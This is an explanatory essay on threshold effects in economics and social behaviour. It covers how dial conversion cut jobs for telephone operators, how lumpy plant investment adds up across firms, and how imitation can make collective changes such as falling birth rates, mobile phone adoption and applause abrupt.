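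The national number of operators is even less informative, because the network grew faster than machines replaced people. The telephone industry employed about 135,000 operators in 1920 and 182,000 in 1930, an increase of a third, although a third of Bell's telephones switched to dial during that decade. In 1940 the industry still employed 153,000, more than before the change began.

Young, white, American-born women had held most of these jobs, and their numbers changed more. The census counted about 92,000 of them in 1920, 108,000 in 1930 and 42,000 in 1940. The dial can't account for all of the steep fall in the 1930s, because the Depression also reduced demand for telephones, and the industry had about a million fewer telephones in 1932 than in 1927. Separating the two causes requires comparing places that had converted to dial with places that had not.

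### The drop after a cutover

AT&T's regional companies decided when to convert each exchange, and the corporate archives contain no complete list of dates. Feigenbaum and Gross therefore had assistants search more than 26,000 pages of old newspapers, and combined the results with a 1937 company document covering the larger cities. They matched the dates to census records for 2,922 cities, of which 332 had their first cutover by April 1940. For most of the analysis they used the 2,845 cities with at most 100,000 people in 1920, including 261 that had converted.

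Their method, an *event study*, lines cities up by the time since their own cutover instead of by calendar year. In simplified form, the equation is

Y(i,t) = c(i) + d(t) + Σₛ βₛ · D(i,t,s) + controls + error

Here Y(i,t) is the logarithm of the number of young, white, American-born women working as operators in city i in census year t. The term c(i) accounts for lasting differences between cities, and d(t) accounts for changes common to all cities, such as the national effect of the Depression. D(i,t,s) equals 1 if the census took place s years after the city's first cutover and 0 otherwise; s is negative for censuses before the cutover. Each βₛ measures how far the number of operators differs from its level just before the cutover, after allowing for what happened in the other cities. The controls let cities of different sizes develop differently over time, since larger cities converted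 earlier and also changed in other ways.

The comparison is fair only if the converted cities would otherwise have developed like unconverted cities of similar size. Rates of employment, marriage and school attendance had followed similar paths in both groups. Event studies can also produce wrong estimates when they compare cities that convert later with cities that have already converted. That is a minor concern here, because more than 90% of the cities had no cutover by 1940, and three alternative estimation methods gave consistent results.

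After a cutover, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80%. Both the article in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* and the 2022 revision of its working paper, *Answering the Call of Automation* (2020), report this range. Each census counted women who were then aged 16 to 25, so the figure describes the jobs open to later cohorts of young women in a converted city, not what happened to the operators who had worked there before.

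Feigenbaum and Gross describe the fall as immediate and permanent, although the census took place only once every ten years. Their results are divided into two-year intervals, but each interval contains a different set of cities. In the 1930 census, a city converted in 1929 shows the effect after one year, and a city converted in 1925 shows it after five. Nobody has tracked the number of operators in a single city from month to month. The claim that the drop was immediate is still convincing, because newspapers describe cutovers that took minutes. The claim that it was permanent rests on roughly two decades of observation, since very few cities had converted early enough to be observed for longer.

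According to Feigenbaum and Gross, the share of young women working as operators rose by about 20% in cities that were about to convert, because growing demand for operators was one of AT&T's reasons for replacing them. Someone checking those figures for signs of decline would have found none before the cutover, but local newspapers sometimes reported the plan years in advance.

### Different thresholds inside one company

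A single firm converted different cities at different times, even though its operators provided the same service everywhere and it made its own equipment. The main reason was that manual switching became harder as a local market grew. With N subscribers there are N(N − 1)/2 possible connections, which is more than a billion for 45,000 subscribers. In a large city, operators had to learn more exchange names and reach more positions on the switchboard, and a call had to pass through more operators.

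Feigenbaum and Gross express this by letting the running cost of manual switching grow with the square of the number of subscribers, as a·N²/2. Dial switching has a lower cost factor, a′, but requires an investment k. It pays when the saving exceeds the investment:

(a − a′) · N²/2 > k, or N > √(2k / (a − a′))

A town with a tenth as many subscribers as a city saves only a hundredth as much from dial, so the equipment has to become a hundred times cheaper, relative to the cost it saves per connection, before dial pays there. Large markets therefore converted first, and small ones converted only as the technology improved. Because 43.5% of Americans lived in rural areas in 1940, the last part of the curve was bound to be slow. In the terms used for lakes and forests, the driver is the cost of dial service, and each market's threshold is the cost at which dial begins to pay. Dial could also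 begin to pay in a growing town while the cost stayed the same.

The square is probably too steep. Between 1902 and 1917, before AT&T adopted the dial, the number of telephones in the country grew fivefold, but the industry's workforce per million calls fell from 15.5 to 12.0. That workforce includes linemen and clerks as well as operators, and the figure averages small towns with large cities, so the cost per call could still have risen in the largest markets. The order in which cities converted supports the argument whatever the exact formula.

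| First cutover | Number of cities | Average adult population in 1910 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1920 | 29 | 38,900 |
| 1921–1925 | 62 | 116,800 |
| 1926–1930 | 114 | 43,900 |
| 1931–1935 | 67 | 18,400 |
| 1936–1940 | 60 | 9,100 |
| None by 1940 | 2,660 | 4,100 |

(The last row comes from a slightly larger sample of 2,992 cities.) From 1921 on, the cities in each group are smaller on average than those in the group before. The earliest group breaks the pattern because most of its cities converted before AT&T started installing automatic switches. Independent telephone companies were the first to buy the switches, especially for small rural exchanges where they struggled to staff a switchboard around the clock. The order in which places adopted the switches therefore depended on why companies bought them.

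The table also shows how 11% of cities could account for most of the change, because by 1940 about 54% of the urban population lived in a city with at least one cutover. Counting cities would have given a very different impression of how far the dial had spread than counting telephones.

Size still leaves much of the timing unexplained. Lawrence, Massachusetts, converted in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939. Worcester, somewhat larger, converted in June 1930. Among cities that converted by 1940, population, income, union activity, the make-up of the workforce and the state together explain only about a third of the variation in dates. Managers at some two dozen regional companies chose the dates, sometimes for reasons of their own. Operators could not have predicted their town's conversion date from the national curve,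 and could have estimated it only roughly from the town's size.

The examples of Lawrence and Lowell also suggest that a conversion in one city had little effect on its neighbours. One reason is that AT&T developed equipment that let dial and manual exchanges connect calls to each other, so converting one place didn't force the next to follow. Without it, the network might have had to change in much larger blocks. Earlier conversions did influence later ones, because the company learned something from every cutover that made the next ones easier. But exchanges all over the country could benefit from those lessons, so they would have sped up the whole process more than they set off chains of conversions between neighbouring cities.

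### Cities with many exchanges

Feigenbaum and Gross left the large cities out of their main analysis because those cities did not convert all at once. The 1937 document gives the date of each city's first cutover and the percentage of its telephones then on dial, which the researchers updated to 1940. Among cities of up to 100,000 people that had started converting by 1940, nearly all were entirely on dial by then, even if they had started recently, which suggests that they converted all at once. In cities of 200,000 to 500,000, the percentage depended on how long ago the first cutover had taken place. Almost all cities above half a million had started before 1925, yet many were still only partly converted in 1940.

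In a large city, the first cutover only began a gradual change. Suppose a city has 20 exchanges of equal size and each conversion removes 80% of the young operators in that exchange. The first cutover reduces the city's total by 4%, which ordinary growth could hide. New York had hundreds of exchanges, so its total would have changed gradually, much as the national total did. To measure the effect in large cities, Feigenbaum and Gross instead compared changes between 1910 and 1940 with the share of telephones on dial, and found similar results.

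Even within a single exchange, the change did not always reach every subscriber. When Wall Street switched to dial telephones, the banker J. P. Morgan refused to dial, and the telephone company laid a special line to his office so he could keep speaking to an operator.

### Later cohorts and displaced operators

Operating a switchboard was an entry-level job with staff turnover of up to 40% a year. With so many operators leaving each year, a job that employed about 4% of young, white, American-born working women in 1920 may have employed nearly 14% of those born around 1900 at some point in their lives. A cutover closed this route into work for everyone who came later.

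Even so, Feigenbaum and Gross find no fall in the overall employment of later cohorts. After a cutover, the share of all young women aged 16 to 25 who worked as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, while the share with any job rose by 0.03 points. The second estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.43 points. A fall as large as the loss of operator jobs is only 1.6 standard errors away, so the employment figures alone do not firmly rule it out.

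The evidence on other occupations makes a full recovery more plausible. Among young women with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.51 percentage points, while the share in secretarial and typing jobs rose by 0.52 points and the share in restaurant work by 0.81. Other occupations had to gain some share, since the shares add up to 100%, but if the lost share had spread over them in proportion to their size, secretarial work would have gained only about 0.18 points and restaurant work about 0.06.

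Most of the growth in secretarial work was in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross take this as a sign that employers found new uses for workers the telephone company no longer hired. One example they give is the medical stenographer, who took notes for doctors. They found no clear fall in wages, although their data could not rule out changes of up to 10% in either direction. The youngest women did somewhat worse than the employment rate indicates. More of those aged 16 to 20 went into restaurants, and the typical pay of their occupations was about 2% lower.

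The average across cities also hides some losses. Young women's employment fell after cutovers in the places where the Depression was most severe. It also appears to have fallen in cities that depended heavily on manufacturing, where most of the jobs went to men.

The operators who lost their jobs are harder to trace, because most women changed their surname when they married and so are hard to match from one census to the next. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees compiled by amateur genealogists on the website FamilySearch to follow 16,253 operators from 1920 to 1930 and 11,220 from 1930 to 1940. They compared operators in converted cities with those in unconverted ones and, where possible, compared each operator with working women of similar age and family situation in her own neighbourhood.

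Ten years later, women whose city had converted were about 8 percentage points less likely to be operators in the telephone industry, so roughly a third fewer had stayed than would have otherwise. Few had found another job in the industry or at a private switchboard. Operators who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Women of all ages who still worked were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paid occupation, and the typical pay of their occupations was around 5% lower than it would have been without the conversion.

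A census every ten years misses most of what happened in between. For a 1933 report, the federal Women's Bureau surveyed 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were back with the telephone company, 33 worked in other industries, and 27 were in neither group. Many of those who had found work had been unemployed for a time, and many earned less than before.

City totals couldn't have revealed these losses, however often someone collected them. After ten years most of the displaced women were too old to count as young workers, and the older ones in particular had become more likely to move away. New workers replaced them in the totals for their age group and their city. Only records that followed individual people could show that the adjustment was largely between generations and that the losses fell on those who already had the job.

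### One company and one task

AT&T owned the regional companies and the factory that made the switches, and by 1932 it served 79% of the country's telephones. In most cities, subscribers who wanted a dial telephone couldn't get one from a competitor. Where firms compete for customers, one firm's conversion may push its rivals to follow, so the shifts would depend on each other more than they did here. Feigenbaum and Gross leave open how competition affected AT&T's timing in the few markets where it had rivals.

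Regulation also affected what followed. AT&T's companies usually raised local rates when they introduced the dial, citing the cost of the equipment. Customers therefore gained little, and the dial saved less than an hour and a half a year per business telephone. In an industry that passed its savings on to customers, lower prices could increase demand and create more jobs, so the recovery in employment might come from a different source or at a different speed.

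The task was unusually narrow. Connecting local calls was most of a local operator's job, the census had a separate code for her occupation, and a machine took over the task on a known date. Even so, AT&T had to change its telephones, directories, billing and numbering, and it put letters on the dial so that callers could still use exchange names. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) conclude that even a narrow task can be hard to automate if it interacts with many others.

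Robots, software and AI usually take over parts of many jobs, often without anything like a cutover. Feigenbaum and Gross think local operators lost their work more abruptly than most people whose occupations are at risk today. Their findings on employment may therefore also apply to slower changes, which give young people more time to choose another career. The sharp local drop is less likely to recur, because it depended on a technology that a whole town had to adopt on the same night.

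## Factory investment that comes in bursts but adds up to a smooth series

A telephone exchange converted to dial once, when the saving had grown large enough to cover the cost of the new switches. A factory faces a similar decision repeatedly, because its machines wear out and demand for its products changes. After a burst of investment, the plant goes back to waiting and later crosses the same threshold again, so the burst is not a regime shift. In the earlier cases the total depended on how widely the thresholds were spread, but here it would depend on how far each plant currently is from its threshold even if all plants had the same one.

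### Why a firm waits and then invests in one step

Suppose a firm has a desired amount of capital, meaning machines and buildings, and loses some profit whenever it has more or less than that. Installing new machines often has a fixed cost, because the firm has to plan the project, stop the production line and retrain its staff however many machines it buys. This makes frequent small purchases expensive, so the firm's best policy is to do nothing until its capital is far enough from the desired level, and then make up the whole difference at once. Economists call this an *(S,s) rule*, after the level at which the firm acts and the level to which it returns.

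A simple version shows how long the firm waits. Wear and growing demand reduce its capital, relative to the desired level, by μ a year. A gap of z costs b·z²/2 a year in lost profit, and every adjustment costs F. If the firm lets its capital slide from w/2 above the desired level to w/2 below it, it adjusts every w/μ years, and its average yearly cost is

b·w²/24 + F·μ/w

The first term is the profit lost by having the wrong amount of capital, and the second is the fixed cost divided by the years between adjustments. Their sum is smallest when

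w = (12·F·μ/b)^(1/3)

Suppose μ is 10% and a gap of 20% costs the firm 2% of its annual profit. With a fixed cost of about 5% of a year's profit, w is 40%, so the firm waits four years and then buys 40% of its desired capital at once. Because w is proportional to the cube root of the fixed cost, even small fixed costs produce long pauses. If the fixed cost were only an eighth as large, the firm would still wait two years.

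### What plant records show

*Capital Adjustment Patterns in Manufacturing Plants* (Doms and Dunne, 1998) examined more than 13,700 American plants between 1972 and 1988. In a given year, capital grew by less than 2.5% at about half the plants and by more than 20% at about 11% of them. A typical plant made between 25% and 40% of its investment over the 17 years in a single episode. Even spending would have come to about 6% of the total each year. Patterns varied enormously between plants, however, and some invested fairly steadily.

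The figure of one half overstates how many plants invested little, because it measures growth after depreciation. A plant that replaced exactly what had worn out counts as having barely grown. Cooper and Haltiwanger (2006), in *On the Nature of Capital Adjustment Costs*, looked at investment before depreciation in about 7,000 large plants over the same period. A plant's investment in a year was between -1% and 1% of its capital in only 8% of cases, and more than 20% in about 19%. These bursts accounted for roughly half of all investment in the sample. A plant's investment in one year was almost uncorrelated with its investment in the next (0.06), while the national total usually changes much more slowly.

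Cooper and Haltiwanger conclude that a mixture of fixed costs and costs that rise smoothly with the amount invested fits the plant data best. This is plausible because most plants make routine purchases between their large projects. The records are also an imperfect measure of how sharp the bursts are. A project that runs from autumn to spring appears as two years of moderate investment, and managers of a large plant may replace its machines at different times. The sample also includes only plants that operated throughout the period, so it leaves out the construction of new factories, which is among the lumpiest kinds of investment.

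### Prices that jump while the price level glides

The clearest proof that staggered jumps can cancel out comes from a model of prices. In 1987 the economists Andrew Caplin and Daniel Spulber modeled an economy in which every firm pays a fixed cost, known as a *menu cost*, to change its price. The money supply grows at a varying rate but never falls. As it grows, each firm's price falls relative to the money supply. When this relative price reaches a lower limit, s, the firm raises it to an upper limit, S.

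Let D be the distance between the two limits, and suppose that firms' relative prices are spread evenly over it. If money grows by a small percentage g, every relative price slips by g. The firms that hit the lower limit are those that were within g of it, which is a share g/D of all firms, and each raises its price by D. The price level therefore rises by

(g/D) · D = g

The average price level rises by the same percentage as the money supply, so the extra money has no effect on output. For example, if the money supply grows by 2% and firms change their prices only in steps of 10%, a fifth of the firms raise their prices and the rest leave them unchanged.

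In this proof, the even spread keeps the share of firms near the lower limit in proportion to the growth in money. The spread also stays even after each increase. A firm that leaves at the bottom reappears at the top, so the firms are like points on a circle. Moving all the points by the same distance keeps them evenly spread, so the next increase in money works in the same way as the last.

Which firms act also matters. In the example, the price level keeps up because the firms that reprice are the ones that have fallen furthest behind. If a random fifth of the firms returned to the upper limit instead, their average increase would be 7% and the price level would rise by only 1.4%. *Menu Costs and Phillips Curves* (Golosov and Lucas, 2007) uses the example to criticise models in which firms reprice at random times.

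The result fails without the even spread. The same arithmetic applies to factories that let their capital run down until it is 40% below the desired level, then buy the missing 40%. Suppose a rise in demand adds 5 percentage points to every factory's shortfall.

| Shortfalls before the rise in demand | Average shortfall | Firms that invest | Total investment, as a share of desired capital |
|---|---|---|---|
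| Spread evenly from 0 to 40% | 20% | 12.5% | 5% |
| Spread evenly from 10% to 30% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Half from 0 to 5%, half from 35% to 40% | 20% | 50% | 20% |

The average shortfall is the same in each economy, but only the first absorbs the shock as smoothly as Caplin and Spulber's example. If all firms also moved at the same speed, any bunching would last forever. In practice, a lost customer or a new product affects one firm and not another, which tends to break up the bunches. *Heterogeneity and Output Fluctuations in a Dynamic Menu-Cost Economy* (Caballero and Engel, 1993) extends the neutrality result to firms that differ in their shocks, demand and adjustment costs. It also shows that the spread of firms helps determine whether the economy has only one possible outcome when each firm's best price depends on other firms' prices.

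### The case that bursts matter for the total

A recession or a boom hits many firms at once, and can push them towards the threshold or away from it faster than individual shocks spread them out again. Caballero and Engel (1999), in *Explaining Investment Dynamics in U.S. Manufacturing*, built a model of investment on this idea. They replaced the sharp threshold with a probability of investing, Λ(x), that rises with the firm's shortfall x. One reason for doing so is that the fixed cost varies, so that a firm may act early when a good opportunity comes along. If f(x) is the share of firms with shortfall x, total investment is

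I = Σ x · Λ(x) · f(x)

If Λ were the same for every firm, the total would be that constant times the average shortfall, and the rest of the distribution wouldn't matter. But if Λ rises with x, a shock makes the firms that were about to invest buy slightly more, and it also leads some firms that would otherwise have waited to make up their whole shortfall. The size of this second effect depends on how many firms are close to investing.

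Caballero and Engel's model fitted investment in equipment and buildings across American manufacturing sectors better than the standard linear models did, including in years they had not used to estimate it. Total investment reacts little in normal times, but after a run of good years it can rise faster than a linear model allows. Caballero and Engel point out that Doms and Dunne had found that total investment follows the number of plants in their largest burst, rather than the size of those bursts. This supports the idea that bursts drive the total, but it doesn't show that bunching matters, because in Caplin and Spulber's economy, too, a larger shock works entirely through the number of firms that act.

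### Interest rates and wages that push back

Caballero and Engel did not model how interest rates and wages would respond. If many firms want to invest in the same year, the economy has to produce more machines and households have to save more to pay for them. Households dislike large swings in consumption, so they save more only if interest rates rise. The higher rates then lead some firms to wait.

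Thomas (2002), in *Is Lumpy Investment Relevant for the Business Cycle?*, added these responses to a model with fixed costs. Its plants still invested in bursts, but total investment was almost indistinguishable from that of a standard model without fixed costs. None of the plants ever reduced its capital, whereas about 10% of real plants do so in an average year. Khan and Thomas (2008), in *Idiosyncratic Shocks and the Role of Nonconvexities in Plant and Aggregate Investment*, corrected this by giving plants lasting differences in productivity and exempting small investments from the fixed cost, and their model matched the observed spread of investment rates. The bursts had a substantial effect on total investment when wages and interest rates were held fixed, but the effect became negligible once these prices could adjust.

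A firm that invests makes it slightly more expensive for every other firm to invest in the same year. This coupling discourages other firms from following, unlike a moving front or imitation between people. It spreads the bursts out and makes total investment smoother than it would be if the firms were independent.

How much smoother depends on how sensitive firms are to the interest rate. Suppose that bunching would raise investment by 10% at an unchanged interest rate. Let each percentage point on the interest rate reduce the investment firms want by e percent and increase what households are willing to finance by h percent. The interest rate then rises by 10/(e + h) points, and investment rises by

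10 · h/(e + h) percent

*Aggregation in Heterogeneous-Firm Models* (Koby and Wolf, 2020) gives e as about 500 in Khan and Thomas's model and about 10 in an early version of a rival model by Thomas Winberry. With e = 500 and an illustrative h of 10, a rise of only 0.02 points in the interest rate reduces the extra investment from 10% to 0.2%. With e = 10 and the same h, half of the extra investment remains.

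A value of 500 follows from ordinary assumptions, even though it looks absurd. If the interest rate rises by one point, the yearly cost of using a machine might go from 10% to 11% of its price. Firms in such a model might then want a fifth less capital. Since they normally replace about a tenth of their capital each year, they would have to cancel two years of investment to shrink it that much, and more if they were more sensitive to cost. They also lose little by waiting when they have no strong reason to invest in a particular year.

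### Evidence against the cancellation

Real firms seem much less flexible. Koby and Wolf used estimates of how firms responded to tax changes that made investment cheaper for some of them than for others, and these imply an e of at most about 7. Comparing firms within the same economy is a good way to measure e because they all face the same interest rate, so the comparison isolates their own response. The method assumes that firms respond to a tax break much as they would to a fall in the interest rate, and Koby and Wolf set out conditions under which it gives an upper limit on e. Even if the true figure were several times larger, it would be far below 500.

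*Lumpy Investment, Business Cycles, and Stimulus Policy* (Winberry, 2021) examines the role of interest rates. In the standard model, real interest rates (rates adjusted for inflation) rise during an expansion, which holds firms back just when many are close to investing. Actual real rates do not behave that way. When Winberry made his model match them, total investment responded more strongly to shocks in expansions than in recessions, because more firms were then likely to start a project.

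Bachmann, Caballero and Engel (2013), in *Aggregate Implications of Lumpy Investment*, had already found this pattern in American data. The immediate response of investment to a shock is about 50% larger at the peak of the business cycle than at the trough. Their model, which has lumpy investment and prices that adjust, reproduces this. Access to credit and other things also change over the cycle, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that lumpiness is the cause, but it is evidence against a model in which the response hardly changes.

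Khan and Thomas's result therefore depends on firms moving their investment between years in response to tiny changes in price, which the evidence does not support. Correcting that assumption does not settle how to model the whole economy. Reiter, Sveen and Weinke (2020) show that lumpy investment can be compatible with realistic effects of monetary policy, but they still consider their model a step short of a theory built up from the behaviour of individual firms.

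### Measuring distances to the threshold

If Caballero and Engel are right, two economies with the same average shortfall can respond very differently to the same tax cut or rise in interest rates, because the response also depends on how firms' distances to the threshold are distributed. On Khan and Thomas's view, knowing this distribution would help little in predicting total investment, although a firm's distance to the threshold would still matter to anyone selling it machines.

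The phase of the business cycle is only a rough substitute for the distribution. Lee (2026), in *Striking While the Iron Is Cold*, models an economy in which large firms react little to changes in interest rates and wages, so their bursts of investment stay synchronised. After a surge in this model, investment becomes much less sensitive to interest rates, and a fall in productivity causes an unusually severe recession. The lower sensitivity can be reconciled with the finding that investment responds most at the peak, because many firms are close to the threshold while a boom builds and few are once they have invested. Two years with equally high total investment could therefore differ greatly in how many firms are close to the threshold.

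Nobody observes these distances directly, because a firm's desired capital does not appear in its accounts. Researchers have to infer it from sales or profits using a model, and errors in the model become errors in the distances. The time since a plant's last burst is a simpler guide. Cooper, Haltiwanger and Laura Power found that a new burst becomes more likely as that time increases. A statistical office could calculate the time since the last burst from records that follow the same plants from year to year, but not from yearly totals or a fresh sample of plants each year.

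Some questions can be answered without the full distribution. Baley and Blanco (2024) derive a few statistics that summarise how investment costs affect the movement of total capital after a shock. Using records of individual firms to calculate these statistics, they find that a gap between the purchase and resale prices of machines makes fluctuations in total capital last twice as long. A government designing a tax break needs more detail. In his 2016 draft, Winberry considers directing the subsidy at firms near their threshold, since subsidising firms that would have invested anyway adds little investment.

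## Birth rates, mobile phones and applause when people imitate each other

Rising prices discourage firms from investing at the same time, but imitation encourages people to act together. Someone who joins a strike or buys a new gadget makes it more likely that others will follow. The strength of influence needed for a whole population to switch at once depends on how much its members differ.

### A riot that depends on one person

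In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined a crowd of 100 people who might start a riot. Each person's threshold here is the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins, not the value of an outside driver. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only one person would riot, even though the average threshold would rise only from 49.50 to 49.51.

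The outcome is this delicate partly because everyone follows their threshold exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated groups of 100 whose thresholds came from a normal distribution with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. When people followed their thresholds exactly, about a quarter of the groups rioted almost to the last person and the others hardly started. When people acted against their thresholds about 3% of the time, practically every group ended up rioting, because someone eventually joined early and filled the gap in the thresholds. Groups of ten remained unpredictable even with these errors.

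But imitation doesn't have to make a city's total number of rioters jump. Granovetter calculates that if crowds of 100 form at random in a city with evenly spread thresholds, about half of them will produce at most one rioter. Any one crowd might riot or disperse, but if hundreds of crowds formed separately, these differences would average out and the citywide total would be fairly steady. The total can jump only if the influence reaches across much of the population.

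### How much imitation it takes

Michard and Bouchaud's model has such an influence. A driver F, such as a falling price, changes slowly for everyone, and each person also responds to the share x of the population that has already switched. The strength of imitation is J, measured in the same units as F. If J is 20, seeing everyone else switch affects a person as much as raising F by 20. With normally distributed thresholds that have a mean of m and a standard deviation of σ, the share that has switched must satisfy

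x = Φ((F + J·x − m)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Without imitation (J = 0), this is the formula for independent units.

Suppose that a small rise in F makes one person switch in a population of N. The share x rises by 1/N, so everyone else's incentive to switch rises by J/N. The number of people whose thresholds lie within that small step is

n = J · (density of thresholds at that point)

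These n people bring in n² more, and so on. As with the carbon feedback in permafrost, the total is 1/(1 − n) as long as n is below 1. Because the density is at most about 0.4/σ, n stays below 1 throughout if

J < σ/0.4, or about 2.5σ

Below this critical value, imitation makes the total steeper but leaves it smooth. Above it, the total jumps.

Michard and Bouchaud code the two choices as −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1. A switch then counts as a change of 2, which halves the constant to about 1.25. (A later review, Bouchaud (2013), in *Crises and collective socio-economic phenomena*, prints 2.5 for the same coding, but its own equation gives 1.25.)

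With σ = 10 and m = 50, the critical value of J is about 25.

| Strength of imitation, J | F when 10% have switched | F when 90% have switched | Steepest rise, in percentage points per unit of F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.2 | 62.8 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 36.2 | 53.8 | 6.6 |
| 20 | 35.2 | 44.8 | 20 |
| 30 | 34.2 | 35.8 | Jump from about 27% to 90% |

The jump in the last row occurs when F reaches about 35.8. If F then falls, the share stays high until F reaches 34.2, where it drops from 73% to 10%. Imitation produces hysteresis in the total, although no individual in this model would show any on their own.

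If people's thresholds differ enough, there is no jump. When imitation is too strong for that, a wider spread of thresholds makes the jump happen earlier, because more people have low thresholds and can set it off. In a more uniform population, the jump happens later and is larger. With J = 30 and σ = 5, it occurs only at F = 40.6, but raises the share from 9% to almost 100%.

This explains a result that puzzled Granovetter. He kept the average riot threshold at 25 and gradually increased the standard deviation. The number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passed 12.2. In the notation above, his crowd has J = 100 and F fixed at 0. The critical J for a standard deviation of 12.2 is only 31, so this crowd would have jumped at some value of F anyway. Increasing the standard deviation lowered that value to 0, which is why diversity seems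 to cause the jump. The jump would disappear only if the standard deviation exceeded about 40.

All this assumes that everyone responds to the same average, as people might respond to opinion polls or published sales figures. If they watch only a few others, the outcome also depends on who is connected to whom, as it does for dispersal between ecological patches. Bouchaud notes that in a branching network, imitation can produce a jump only if everyone has at least four neighbours.

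### A trace of imitation in the speed of change

Nobody can observe J directly, and people's thresholds are rarely known, so Michard and Bouchaud looked for a sign of imitation in the total. They plotted the rate of change over time, which rises to a peak and then falls, and compared the peak's height h with its width w in different populations.

Without imitation, a population that changes in half the time must change twice as fast, so h is proportional to 1/w. Close to the critical value of J, the relation is different. Let f be the distance of F from the point where half the population has switched, let y be the share above or below one half, and let ε be the amount by which J falls short of its critical value. Near the midpoint,

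f ≈ ε·y + c·y³

where c is a constant that depends on the thresholds. The slope of y against f is 1/(ε + 3c·y²). It has a maximum of 1/ε and falls to half of that when 3c·y² = ε, which happens at a value of f proportional to ε^(3/2). The height therefore grows as 1/ε while the width shrinks as ε^(3/2), so

h is proportional to w^(−2/3)

If one population's peak is twice as high as another's, it should be about 35% as wide, rather than 50%. The rest of the change happens in long tails before and after the peak.

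This prediction is useful because it doesn't depend on the exact distribution of thresholds. Bouchaud states that it does require the driver to change at a similar speed in every population and J to be not too far from its critical value. If populations differ only in how diverse they are or in how fast the driver changes, the exponent should be 1.

### The three data sets

Michard and Bouchaud rescaled every series to have the same total change, calculated the change from one period to the next, and fitted a bell curve plus a constant background to these changes to obtain h and w.

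| Change | Sample | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in birth rates | 12 European countries, 1950–2000 | 0.71 ± 0.11 |
| Rise in mobile phones in use | 5 European countries, 1994–2003 | 0.62 ± 0.07 |
| Fading of applause | 17 recordings from a Paris concert studio | 0.64 ± 0.07 |

(The paper's abstract swaps the first two exponents.) All three exponents are close to 2/3. The exponent for births is 2.6 standard errors below 1, and the other two are more than 5 standard errors below 1.

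In most of the countries, birth rates fell fastest around 1970. The fall was sharp in West Germany and drawn out in Portugal. Germany also had the sharpest rise in mobile phones, and its birth rate fell almost as quickly as phones spread in Italy. Michard and Bouchaud argue that access to contraception set off the decline, but that this shared cause cannot explain why the decline's shape varied so much between countries. None of the birth or phone curves jumped. The number of phones could not have jumped, because companies can sell only so many at a time.

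Applause comes closest to a controlled experiment. The recordings cover 22 performances by French-speaking artists before two audiences of about 1,000 people, in March 2003 and March 2004. The driver is the time since the applause began, and a person's threshold is how long they would clap if they were alone. People also hear how loud the applause still is, and few want to be the last one clapping. In some recordings the applause took more than 10 seconds to die away. In two it stopped in less than a second, which is close to the shortest time that can be measured given the room's echo. The model predicts a gradual ending when J is below its critical value and an abrupt one when J is above it.

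A fourth data set, on crime in American states from 1960 to 2000, was inconclusive. Crime rose sharply in the 1960s, but so similarly in every state that there were no differences in height and width to compare.

### Other explanations

Three exponents near 2/3 from such different data are striking, but the test is weaker than the small errors suggest. Because every series has the same total change after rescaling, bell curves that contained all of that change would give an exponent of 1 by arithmetic alone. An exponent below 1 therefore means only that the narrower peaks contain a smaller part of the total change. Imitation near the critical value would have this effect, but so would a slow trend with a burst of faster change on top, if the shorter bursts were also smaller.

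Measurement error also lowers the estimated exponent. Michard and Bouchaud put the typical error of a fitted height or width at about 20%. With a true exponent of 1, an ordinary regression would give roughly 0.7 if the true widths differed between countries by about 30%, and about 0.9 if they differed by 60%. The second case is probably closer to the truth, since the differences between countries were much larger than the fitting errors, but the phone data cover only five countries, too few to be confident.

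An abrupt change could also come from a driver that suddenly speeds up, which the test assumes didn't happen. Phone sales in all five countries peaked in the first half of 2000. The countries may have had similar thresholds, but cheaper phones or call tariffs could also have raised sales in all of them at the same time. The birth-rate index falls temporarily when couples postpone having children, so the decline can look sharper than the change in how many children people want. In the concert studio, a performer starting to speak might make everyone stop clapping at once, without any need for imitation.

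Bouchaud acknowledges that imitation is generally hard to tell apart from shared information or culture. He reports one later test of the exponent, in which Challet and Krause found 0.55 ± 0.16 for soap sales in a Swiss online supermarket. That agrees with 2/3, but shoppers are unlikely to copy each other's soap purchases. The result may suggest that exponents below 1 are easy to obtain without much imitation.

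Data on individuals provide more direct evidence. *The dynamics of audience applause* (Mann, Faria and colleagues, 2013) compares several hypotheses about how clapping spreads after an academic talk. The chance that a person started to clap rose in proportion to the number of people already clapping, regardless of where those people sat. This supports the assumption that people respond to the audience as a whole. Stopping also depended on others, but less so, which is a problem for Michard and Bouchaud because their evidence comes from how applause ends. But a polite audience at a talk may behave differently from one at a concert.

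Controlled experiments can separate imitation from shared causes because the experimenter decides what people see of each other's choices. Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran such an experiment in 2006 with an artificial online music market. According to Bouchaud, stronger social influence made the products' market shares more unequal and the winners harder to predict. This shows that imitation can distort a collective outcome, but the experiment concerned a choice among many products and did not test for a sudden switch between states as a driver slowly changed.

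Models in this field often go untested. Castellano, Fortunato and Loreto (2007) complain in *Statistical physics of social dynamics* that researchers justified many of them with vague plausibility arguments and paid very little attention to checking them against data. Macy and Evtushenko note that Granovetter's original article contained no empirical test either. The claim that strong imitation can overcome the smoothing effect of averaging is mathematically sound and plausible for crowds, but it is much less certain how close any particular population is to the critical value.

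### Why a smooth record is not reassuring

The early part of a change is a poor guide to how it will continue. In the worked example, the share of people who have switched reaches 10% at almost the same value of F whether or not people imitate each other. At that point, the share rises by 1.8 percentage points per unit of F without imitation (J = 0) and by 3.7 with it (J = 30). The population with imitation is then only 1.6 units of F away from its jump, yet it is still changing more slowly than the other population will at its steepest. Anyone who extended the curve from there would expect a gradual transition.

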